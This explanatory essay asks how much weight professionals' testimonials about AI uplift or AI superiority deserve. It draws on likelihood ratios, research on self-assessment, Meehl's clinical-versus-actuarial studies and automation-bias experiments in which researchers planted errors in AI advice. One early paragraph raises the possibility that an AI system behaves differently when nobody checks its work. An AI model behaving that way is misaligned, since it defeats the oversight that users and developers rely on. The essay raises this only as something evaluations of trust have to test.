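# How far to trust professionals who say that AI improved their work or outperforms them

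## What a professional's report about AI can be evidence of

A practitioner report is a working professional's account of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system did for their work, or of how the system compares with them. For example, a doctor writes that the software caught something she would have missed, a programmer says in a survey that an assistant halves the time a task takes, or a researcher at an AI company says that the newest model does his job better than he does. Companies put these reports in product announcements, hospitals collect them in evaluations, and journalists like them because they come from people who know the work. Gathering them also costs far less than running a controlled trial.

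Professionals' reports about AI vary enormously in their value as evidence. That value depends on exactly what the professional claims, how often people make the same claim when it is false, and whether many reporters make the same mistake. When the AI outperforms the professional, it also depends on whether the professional can tell. The professional's sincerity matters little. Psychologists and philosophers had studied most of these problems well before professionals began reporting on AI.

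### Three claims that need different comparisons

A professional who says "it helped me" is comparing a piece of work they produced with AI to the version they would have produced without it. The difference is the uplift, which can be in speed (time per task) or value (the worth of the output). The version without AI is the counterfactual, which the professional never observed. Suppose a programmer finishes a feature in three hours with an assistant and says it saved her two. She observed the three hours, but she estimated that the work would have taken five without AI, based on memories of similar tasks and a guess about this one. Any error in that estimate produces an equal error in the time she says she saved. A randomised trial replaces her estimate with results from real tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

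Testing the claim "it is better than I am" requires the system's and the professional's answers to the same cases, and an independent standard such as the actual outcome, an answer key, or a judge who does not know whose work is whose. It does not require the counterfactual that "it helped me" does. Either claim can be true without the other. A spell-checker can help a novelist even though she is the better judge of prose. A diagnostic program can be more accurate than a doctor without improving her results, if she overrules it when it is right and follows it when it is wrong.

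The claim "It can be trusted" covers future uses and outputs that nobody checked. Supporting it requires error rates across the full range of cases, including rare ones and those where errors do serious harm, and a comparison of how the system behaves when somebody checks its work and when nobody does. This comparison is relevant to alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its users and developers intend, including when nobody checks. A professional's months of satisfied use show at most how the system behaves when somebody checks.

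In ordinary speech, people mix observations, comparisons and policies. In "It found the bug in ten seconds, it's better than me, I just let it run now," the first clause is an observation, the second is a comparison that nobody carried out, and the third is a policy.

### How far one report should move a listener

The strength of a report as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if the claim is false

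To get their new odds on the claim, a listener should multiply the odds they gave it before hearing the report by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds should stay the same, even if the testimony is moving.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an assistant improved someone's work, and that person then says "it helped". Suppose also that 95% of the users it helped say this, but so do 80% of the users it didn't help, because the tool was pleasant to use, the work felt lighter, or their boss had paid for it. Helped users are then 1.19 times as likely as unhelped users to say it helped (95/80), so the listener's belief rises from 50% to 54%. If only 20% of unhelped users said it helped, the ratio would be 4.75 (95/20), and the belief would rise to 83%.

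Users whom AI helped behave the same way in both cases. The cases differ only in how unhelped users behave, and a satisfaction survey can't show this because the people running it don't know which users those are. Unhelped users who say AI helped them need not be lying. In one randomised trial, software developers felt faster than they were, and presumably meant what they told the researchers.

Some reports are stronger evidence than "it helped" because few people could make them if the AI hadn't helped. For example, an engineer might say that the assistant pointed to a particular line, that she changed it and that the crash stopped. Her report is strong evidence that the assistant found the bug, but her estimate of how long she would have needed to find it herself is weaker evidence of how much time she saved.

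### Why more reports do not remove a common error

If one report is weak, the obvious remedy is to ask more people. Whether this works depends on how their errors relate. A simple model splits each report into three parts:

report = true effect + shared bias + personal error

The shared bias is the same for everyone in the group. Personal errors differ from one reporter to the next and tend to cancel in an average, which the bias does not. For n reports,

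variance of the average = variance of the shared bias + (variance of the personal error ÷ n)

Suppose professionals report how many hours they save per day. The listener's uncertainty about their shared bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 hours, and their personal errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 hours. A single report then has a typical error of 0.58 hours. Averaging 16 reports lowers the error to about 0.33 hours, and averaging 1,000 lowers it to about 0.30, so the additional 984 reports reduce the error by less than two minutes.

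The survey will look more accurate than it is. With 1,000 answers, the usual standard error, calculated from the scatter among respondents, is about one minute. The real error is about eighteen minutes, but the standard error misses the shared bias because shifting every answer equally doesn't change the scatter. With these numbers, the average of 1,000 reports that share the bias is about as accurate as the average of three reports without it.

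Averaging many people's reports does not remove an error they share. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, used predictions from 665 economics students in Moscow, who guessed their grade out of 100 halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus point for coming within three points. In 2017, 168 students predicted 38.5 on average and got 33.3. Individual errors had a standard deviation of 12.7, so the average should have been accurate to about one point, but it was five points too high. In the other three years, students underestimated their grades by about three to four points on average. Magnus and Peresetsky subtracted each year's average error before their analysis, which they could do only because they had the grades. Practitioners' reports could be corrected in a similar way by measuring actual performance for a random subset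 and using the results to adjust the rest.

For yes-or-no opinions the philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out the corresponding result. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks when a second expert's agreement should add to a layperson's belief in a hypothesis H. If experts X and Y both believe H, the likelihood ratio for the pair is X's own ratio multiplied by this one:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

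When Y is as likely to go along with X's mistakes as with X's correct beliefs, that factor equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's extreme case is a guru with slavish followers, but the same holds for someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

If ten colleagues each say "it helped", their reports are much stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose the tool helps either everyone in their job or no one, and each report has a weak likelihood ratio of 1.19. Ten independent reports have a combined ratio of about 5.6, which raises a listener's belief that the tool helps from 50% to 85%. If nine of the ten colleagues picked up their view from the first, that belief rises only to 54%.

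In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady disputes the general principle that non-independent agreement adds no weight, and holds that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The cancellation is simple algebra, so the open question is how often real people only repeat what they have heard. Many people do more than that. A colleague who hears the praise, tries the tool on her own hard cases and then agrees has added evidence, and Goldman counts her kind of agreement as partly independent. Colleagues who read the same launch post and sat through the same demonstration are more like the guru's followers.

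### What is known about people rating themselves

When professionals report that AI improved their work, they are also judging their own performance, and psychologists have tested such judgments for decades. In the most famous study, *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell undergraduates tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them how they compared with their peers. On the logic test, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put their scores at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to recognise one, so those who lack it perform badly and cannot see that they do.

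A fourth study tested the explanation by training people. Students in the bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 out of ten logic problems. Those who were later given a short lesson in how to solve them first estimated that they had solved 5.3, then lowered their estimate to 1.0 after the lesson. Untrained students in the same quarter raised theirs slightly.

Statisticians have disputed the explanation more than the data. Ranking people by one noisy test puts some unlucky people in the bottom group, and because bad luck lowers their scores but not their self-ratings, they appear to overestimate themselves. If people also tend to rate themselves above average, the errors will be large at the bottom and small at the top, even if everyone has equally poor insight. Magnus and Peresetsky show that the limits of the scale alone can produce this pattern, since a student headed for a grade of 97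 can guess at most three points too high but up to 97 too low. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) ran the most careful test. They had 151 students and alumni solve visual puzzles, used one block of 48 to rank their skill and a separate block of 90 to measure their errors, and asked for a confidence rating after each puzzle in the second block. Poor performers were appropriately less confident than good ones. How efficiently people judged their own answers was unrelated to how well they performed, and differences in performance, rather than in insight, drove the pattern.

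The training result is the strongest remaining evidence for the original account, but it is weaker than it looks. A lesson that shows people the right method also shows them that their own was wrong, and anyone would then revise their estimate of how well they did. On balance, it seems doubtful that unskilled people are especially bad at judging their own performance. That doesn't make practitioners' reports more reliable, because under the rival account, people in general, including experts, make vague and somewhat flattering one-off estimates of their own performance.

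The nearest evidence on professionals comes from medicine. In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) screened 725 articles and kept 17 studies that compared clinicians' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an examination, a simulated patient or a supervisor's rating. Of 20 comparisons, 13 showed little, no or an inverse relation, and 7 showed a positive one. In one of the studies, 93 American clinicians rated their confidence at injecting a knee and then did it on a model, and the more confident ones did somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.25). In another, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms from evidence-based medicine. Their explanations were rarely as good as their ratings and never better. Twelve residents who rated their own handling of a simulated dementia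 patient agreed with the faculty on six of seven overall ratings but on none of the 17 specific items. This suggests that more detailed survey questions may not make self-reports more accurate, though twelve people is a very small sample.

Davis and colleagues rightly call this evidence suboptimal. Many participants were trainees, only one study kept the outside observer from knowing the self-ratings, and the measures differed too much to pool. An unreliable outside measure also lowers the correlation, even when the self-rating is accurate.

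Another gap between this research and reports about AI is that the studies concern how good people think they are, while uplift is the difference between their work with AI and without it. A doctor who overrates her diagnoses by the same amount with and without the software still gets the difference right, so ordinary overconfidence need not inflate reports of uplift. Reports are inflated when people overrate only the work they do with AI, for example because machine-written text reads so smoothly that they think it is better than it is.

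### Judging a stronger performer

A professional who says of an AI system "It is better than I am" claims less skill than the system they are grading. Professionals usually test a system on cases they know and count its answers as right when they match their own. Goldman, borrowing a term from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls this direct calibration. It works between equals but can underrate a stronger performer. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the professional is right in 80% of cases, the system is right in 95%, and their errors are independent. They agree in 77% of cases, so the professional would score the system at 77%. By the same method, a system that never erred would score 80%, and one that copied all the professional's answers, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

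A weaker judge can still partly tell good work from bad, though less accurately than a stronger one. Kruger and Dunning called back the students who scored in the top and bottom quarters on their grammar test and had each mark five other students' papers. The marks from the top quarter correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and those from the bottom quarter at 0.37.

Goldman's paper concerns the harder situation in which a novice must choose between two experts without relying on any opinions of their own. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings from third parties, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Arguments help less than one would hope, because the novice often cannot check the premises and has to go by who seems to be winning. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign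 of mastery because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too, and his warning also applies to chatbots, which routinely give such answers.

Practitioners' reports about AI often give no argument. In *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, Boyd (2023) criticizes expert verdicts on AI that are given without method or evidence. His main example is a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy, which relied on a proprietary database and more than 100 experts whom the report did not name. People outside a field identify the real experts partly by how they explain their views and answer criticism, and a verdict alone shows neither. A surgeon who says only "As a surgeon, I can tell you it's better than most of my colleagues" likewise gives outsiders no reasoning to assess.

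When a professional reports a result that is easier to check than to produce, the listener can rely mostly on the check instead of the professional's judgment. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill often can't judge it, but they recognized exceptions. Basketball coaches who can't dunk still know good play, and art appraisers can value calligraphy they could never write. Similarly, finding the two prime factors of a very long number can be extremely hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is quick. A check covers only what it tests, so code that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain.

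Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. They work because a question that only a specialist can answer now may be one that anyone can answer later. Only an astronomer can say today whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can check by looking up. Similarly, a biopsy can show whether a scan was read correctly. A track record counts only if someone writes down the answers before the outcomes are known and keeps all of them. Most practitioner reports don't meet that standard, because they consist of a professional's recollections of the times the system was amazingly right.

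Philosophers disagree about whether a good record can make an AI system an expert or an authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that demonstrated reliability can make some systems epistemic authorities, and examines the view that their outputs should replace the user's own reasons instead of adding to them. Lange finds that the standard objections to such deference, including uncritical acceptance, apply with more force to AI, partly because the systems are opaque and lack the markers that would show when they are failing. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues instead that predictive accuracy cannot give a system genuine expertise, while Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison with human experts and suggest that one thing can be both an instrument and an expert. A professional's claim that an AI system "is better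 than I am" doesn't depend on whether the system counts as an expert, since a record of more right answers on the same cases is enough to establish it. Lange's missing markers matter a great deal for the claim that the system "can be trusted", because a record covers only cases like the ones in it, and the user may get no warning when a new case is different.

The remaining option is to use independent assessors. They must reach their verdict without being influenced by the first professional's enthusiasm, for instance by grading the outputs without hearing what anyone else thought of them.

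### When a report goes against the speaker's interest

Courts and ordinary listeners give extra credit to people who speak against their own interest, and the likelihood ratio shows when this is justified. Whatever pushes a group towards one answer makes that answer weaker evidence and the opposite answer stronger evidence. In the earlier example, 95% of helped users and 80% of unhelped users said "it helped", so 5% and 20% said it did not. A complaint from this group is therefore four times as likely if the tool failed as if it worked, and it lowers a listener's belief that the tool helped from 50% to 20%. Praise from the same group raised that belief by only four points.

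Money is a familiar source of bias. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may also have picked better drugs to study, so bias need not explain the whole gap. Even so, an unfavourable company-funded study deserves a careful read. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through an entire field (a shared bias, in the terms of the model above), such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, because outsiders can hardly see it and the field's own members will confirm one another's claims.

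How much weight a professional's report about AI deserves depends partly on what the speaker stands to gain or lose by making it. A radiologist who admits that a program reads scans better than she does loses some pride and perhaps some income, so her admission deserves extra weight. It deserves much less if she advises the company that sells the program. An AI company's engineer who says the new model could replace him may own shares that rise with the model's reputation, so the statement may serve his interest even though it sounds as if it goes against it. In a workplace where enthusiasm for AI marks a person as up to date, someone who says "I tried it and it slowed me down" is speaking against their own interest.

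A reluctant convert's report gets extra weight because it rules out flattery and wishful thinking, but a convert can be as wrong as an enthusiast about how the work would have gone without AI. Published reports are also a skewed sample, because a sceptic who changed her mind is more likely to get coverage than one who did not.

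## Clinicians who believed they could beat a formula

For most of the twentieth century, many doctors and psychologists believed that no formula could match their judgment. Researchers began testing that belief in the 1920s. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the results and defined the terms of the dispute. In clinical judgment, a person reads the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and combines the facts in their head. In mechanical prediction, a formula, table or algorithm combines them, so the same file always produces the same answer.

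Meehl, a practising psychotherapist, wrote in a 1956 essay that theory and introspection about his own work had convinced him that clinicians had some unique powers. He didn't expect those powers to show in prediction.

### What the comparisons found

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl (1996) could find for *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 3,000 people paroled in Illinois and counted how many of 21 unweighted factors, such as age and type of crime, were in each person's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

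In 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and high school grades. The counsellors had both of those, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and significantly less accurate for men.

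A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia had the most lopsided result of these early cases. Wittman scored patients on 30 items and compared the totals with the psychiatric staff's prognoses. Grove and Meehl reprint the hit rates for five grades of outcome, which come to about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists across all 343 patients. Many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, so the psychiatrists supplied useful observations but combined them badly.

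In 1954, Meehl had about 20 studies comparing clinicians with formulas. He scored one for the clinicians, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a draw. By the 1990s there were 136 studies, with 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win only if the gap was big enough to matter in practice, such as a hit rate of 60% against 50%. The formula won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and 64 were roughly level. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), the full meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average.

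That is a modest advantage, and nearly half the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl count the ties in the formula's favour because it is usually cheaper, which is a sensible reason to use it but doesn't make it more accurate. In most of the studies, though, the clinicians started with an advantage because they had all the formula's information and more. No study gave the formula extra information. Years of experience made little or no difference, and the eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common.

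### How a crude rule can win

Suppose a counsellor and a formula each predict four students' college marks out of 100. The formula averages each student's school mark and test score. The counsellor starts from the same average, then interviews each student and raises or lowers the prediction by five or ten points.

| Student | School mark | Test score | Formula | Counsellor | Actual mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
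| Ana | 80 | 70 | 75 | 85 | 78 |
| Ben | 60 | 70 | 65 | 55 | 66 |
| Cara | 90 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 79 |
| Dan | 70 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 61 |

The formula's predictions are off by 3.5 points on average and the counsellor's by 7. She was right that Ana would beat the formula's prediction, but she raised it far too much. But the case she will remember is that of Cara, whose file looked excellent but whose interview worried her.

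Clinicians can lose to a formula even without a misleading interview, because they don't treat like cases alike. Suppose a formula's predictions correlate with the outcomes at 0.6, and a clinician gives each fact the same weight as the formula does, on average, but wavers from case to case. If the random wavering is three-quarters as large as the spread of the formula's predictions, her correlation falls to

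0.6 ÷ √(1 + 0.75²) = 0.48

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) found this effect in real judgments by 29 clinical psychologists, who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their personality test profiles. Lewis Goldberg fitted an equation to imitate each psychologist's judgments, then tested both on new cases. The equations were almost always slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated (the average correlation with the true diagnosis rose from 0.28 to 0.31). They were more accurate only because they were more consistent, since they contained no information that the psychologists lacked.

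### Why the clinicians did not notice

Many professionals who predict badly for twenty years never find out, because their own decisions determine which outcomes they see. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth explained this in 1978. Suppose 100 people apply to a college where 70 of them would do well, and an admissions officer with no skill at picking students admits 20. About 14 of the 20 will do well, so she can point to a 70% success rate. About 56 of the 80 she rejected would also have done well, but nobody sees that. If good teaching at the college then raises the number who succeed from 14 to 16, the extra successes look like the result of her skill in choosing students.

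Treatment can also make a prediction come true. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

Delayed outcomes have a milder effect. By the time a parolee reoffends or a student drops out, the person who made the prediction has handled hundreds of other cases and may never hear about it.

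Having more information can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a real man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. Between the first and last instalments, the judges' accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, while their estimate of it rose from 33% to 53%.

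Confidence can survive even accurate feedback. In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he felt sure he knew how the candidate would perform. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments barely predicted performance. He believed the statistics but still felt sure about the next candidate, and he later named this the illusion of validity.

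### Broken legs and real expertise

The best argument for the clinicians came from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula gives an 84% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but you learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. You would abandon the 84% estimate. No formula has a term for every rare but decisive fact, and there are many such facts, so a clinician who spots them should be able to improve on the formula.

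Grove and Meehl reply that when the clinician and the formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. A clinician who was right in most of those cases would be more accurate overall. The studies show that clinicians generally aren't more accurate, so they must be wrong most of the time when they overrule the formula.

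That settles how good the overrulings are on the whole, but Grove and Meehl concede that some may still be excellent. Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree in 20 cases. Four are broken legs, and she is right in all of them. In the other 16 she has weighed the usual facts inconsistently, and she is right in four. A hospital that let her overrule the formula every time would be right in 8 of the 20 cases, and one that banned overruling would be right in 12. One that allowed it only for the broken legs would be right in 16. Grove and Meehl wanted clinicians to set a high threshold for overruling, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

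Research on people who are plainly good at their jobs offers a wider defence of expertise. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually came up with a single plan, imagined carrying it out and used it if it seemed to work. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Kahneman, who was known for documenting errors of intuition, expected to disagree with Klein about such cases but mostly agreed with him.

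Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. An infant with an early infection shows signs of it, and a nurse soon learns whether she was right. Even an experienced stock trader has almost nothing to learn from, because any public information that predicted a stock's price would already be reflected in it. They add that people can't tell whether their own intuition is skilled, and that confidence is a poor guide. An outsider should ask about the environment and the person's history in it.

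Professionals are often expert at some tasks in their job and not at others. Kahneman and Klein discuss a 1992 review in which James Shanteau listed professions with good expert performance and professions without it. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and poor at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. This matters when someone cites a doctor's opinion of an AI system, because years of reading scans give a doctor no practice at judging software.

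### Do doctors know something the formula lacks?

Comparing hit rates can't show whether a doctor has useful information that a formula lacks. Suppose an outcome depends partly on facts in the record and partly on facts a doctor learns by talking to the patient. A formula uses the recorded facts precisely and misses the rest, while the doctor uses both but crudely. The formula may well be more accurate, even though the doctor has information that no formula working from that record could have.

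Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such information in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. It pairs patients who are identical on everything the formula uses, then repeatedly swaps the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors know nothing beyond the formula's inputs, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions fit better than nearly all the swapped versions, the doctors were using other information.

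Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. The formula was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for blood results, pulse and other signs. The researchers treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

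| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The score was more accurate overall than the doctors at every cut-off except the most cautious one. But the most accurate cut-off would have sent home 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, which no doctor would accept, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of success here. Cut-offs of 1 and 2 allow a fairer comparison, and at those the score seems to do somewhat better than the doctors.

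Even so, the doctors passed the test, which used 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair could make a difference only if they had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and just one of the two had a bad outcome. That was true of 44 pairs, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. Coin flips would have got about 22 right. The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make severe bleeding more likely and aren't part of the score.

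In practice the gain is small, about 40 extra correct decisions among 2,000 patients. Some of it may not be real, because the test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. Patients admitted to hospital are more likely than those sent home to have a bleeding vessel treated, and that treatment counted as a bad outcome. Alur and colleagues point out that specialists, not the emergency doctors, decided on treatment, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose decisions are meant to affect students' outcomes.

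Still, the result shows that a doctor who is less accurate than the score can have knowledge that would improve it, though people tend to assume otherwise.

### Distrusting algorithms and preferring them

The clinicians had careers and pride at stake, but people with much less to lose also reject good formulas. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as using admissions data to predict how well business school students had done. First, some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw the right answers, some made forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Then they all chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own.

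People who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. In the student task, the human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's. The participants had seen the model make mistakes, and they were less tolerant of its mistakes than of a person's.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same number, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 30% when they thought people had.

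The two results are fairly consistent. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model perform were also quite willing to bet on it. People seem to trust algorithms until they see them err. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

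Neither attitude tracks quality well. One group trusted a number because of its label, and the other abandoned a model that was beating them.

### When an expert concedes

An expert's admission that a machine is better deserves extra weight because it goes against the expert's own interest. But experts' past tendency to overrate themselves against machines doesn't prove that those who now make this admission are right, even if they had to overcome pride and habit to make it. That would require knowing how often such admissions are correct, which the old studies can't be used to estimate.

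The denominator of the likelihood ratio is how often experts concede to a machine that isn't better. Clinicians rarely conceded to formulas that were better, and most carried on as before when formulas matched or beat them. But formulas were clearly worse at hardly any tasks, so the history of clinical prediction offers almost no evidence of how often experts concede by mistake. Mistaken concessions could easily be common with a fashionable product that writes fluently and has yet to make an obvious mistake in front of its user. If they are, a concession is weak evidence that the product is better.

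The clinicians also went wrong because they saw outcomes for only some of their cases, remembered their hits, and grew more confident the more they read. A doctor who has used an AI system for three months and now thinks it outperforms her has usually had the same sort of feedback. She remembers the brilliant diagnosis, but she may never learn what happened to the patients whose cases she and the system both got wrong. Grove and Meehl describe clinical experience as "only a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence" when a licensed professional tells the anecdotes. Their criticism applies whether the anecdotes favor the doctor or the AI system.

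The formula's record of beating clinicians doesn't carry over to general-purpose AI. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's result applies to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, where only average performance counts. The Glasgow-Blatchford score fits that description. It turns nine facts into one number, which researchers have checked against what happened to thousands of patients. A chatbot takes in free text and can produce anything from a diagnosis to a letter to the insurer. Its answer may change when the user rewords the question or asks it again, and the same inconsistency made Goldberg's psychologists less accurate. Grove and Meehl counted a prediction as mechanical only if its output was exactly reproducible, and they warned that an interpretation isn't statistical merely because a computer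 printed it.

A general-purpose system may still beat both the doctor and the score at a given task. To find out, a clinic could have a trainee or a clerk tally the hits and misses over a few hundred cases, as Grove and Meehl recommended for formulas. The clinic would have to repeat the tally whenever the company released a new version of a commercial AI system, whereas a formula needs only one.

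## Radiologists and physicians given wrong machine advice

The clinicians in Meehl's review overruled formulas that were usually right. Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and follow a machine that is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist reports a tumour because the software marked a harmless shadow. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when a radiologist overlooks a real tumour because the software marked nothing.

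Automation bias affects what professionals say about AI as well as their work with it, because someone who has adopted the machine's answer no longer has a view of their own to compare it with.

### The flight simulator experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier measured both errors in the 1990s, in research for NASA. In one experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

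Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map in front of them contradicted every one. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the students who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate tended to have made more errors of both kinds, and so to have caught fewer of its mistakes. They may still have been right that it helped them with the other 88 events. The students as a group relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

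In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots similar tests. When the pilots described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. A professional who says "I checked, and everything agreed" may therefore be sincere but wrong about what she saw.

### Mammograms with planted ratings

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the clearest experimental estimate in medicine comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

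| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating less often than the others, but still more than half the time. They had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

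These drops overstate the harm, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with no suggestions. Some of the radiologists would have misrated some of the 12 images without help, and the right suggestions probably raised their accuracy on the other images. The experimenters also chose the 30% error rate, so it doesn't measure any product's error rate.

A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), included the missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which had marked false aneurysms on some of them. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience may therefore protect people completely in some tasks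 and only partly in others, though both studies had very few senior readers.

### Physicians and a chatbot's planted errors

A chatbot gives reasons in fluent prose, not just a number like a suggested BI-RADS rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors who knew about AI's weaknesses would still follow its mistakes. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors, and graded their diagnostic reasoning with a composite score.

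NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, and that those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower. It hardly matters that GPT-4o is now an old model, because the researchers planted the errors and were testing the physicians. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT makes diagnosis worse on balance, since both groups had access to it.

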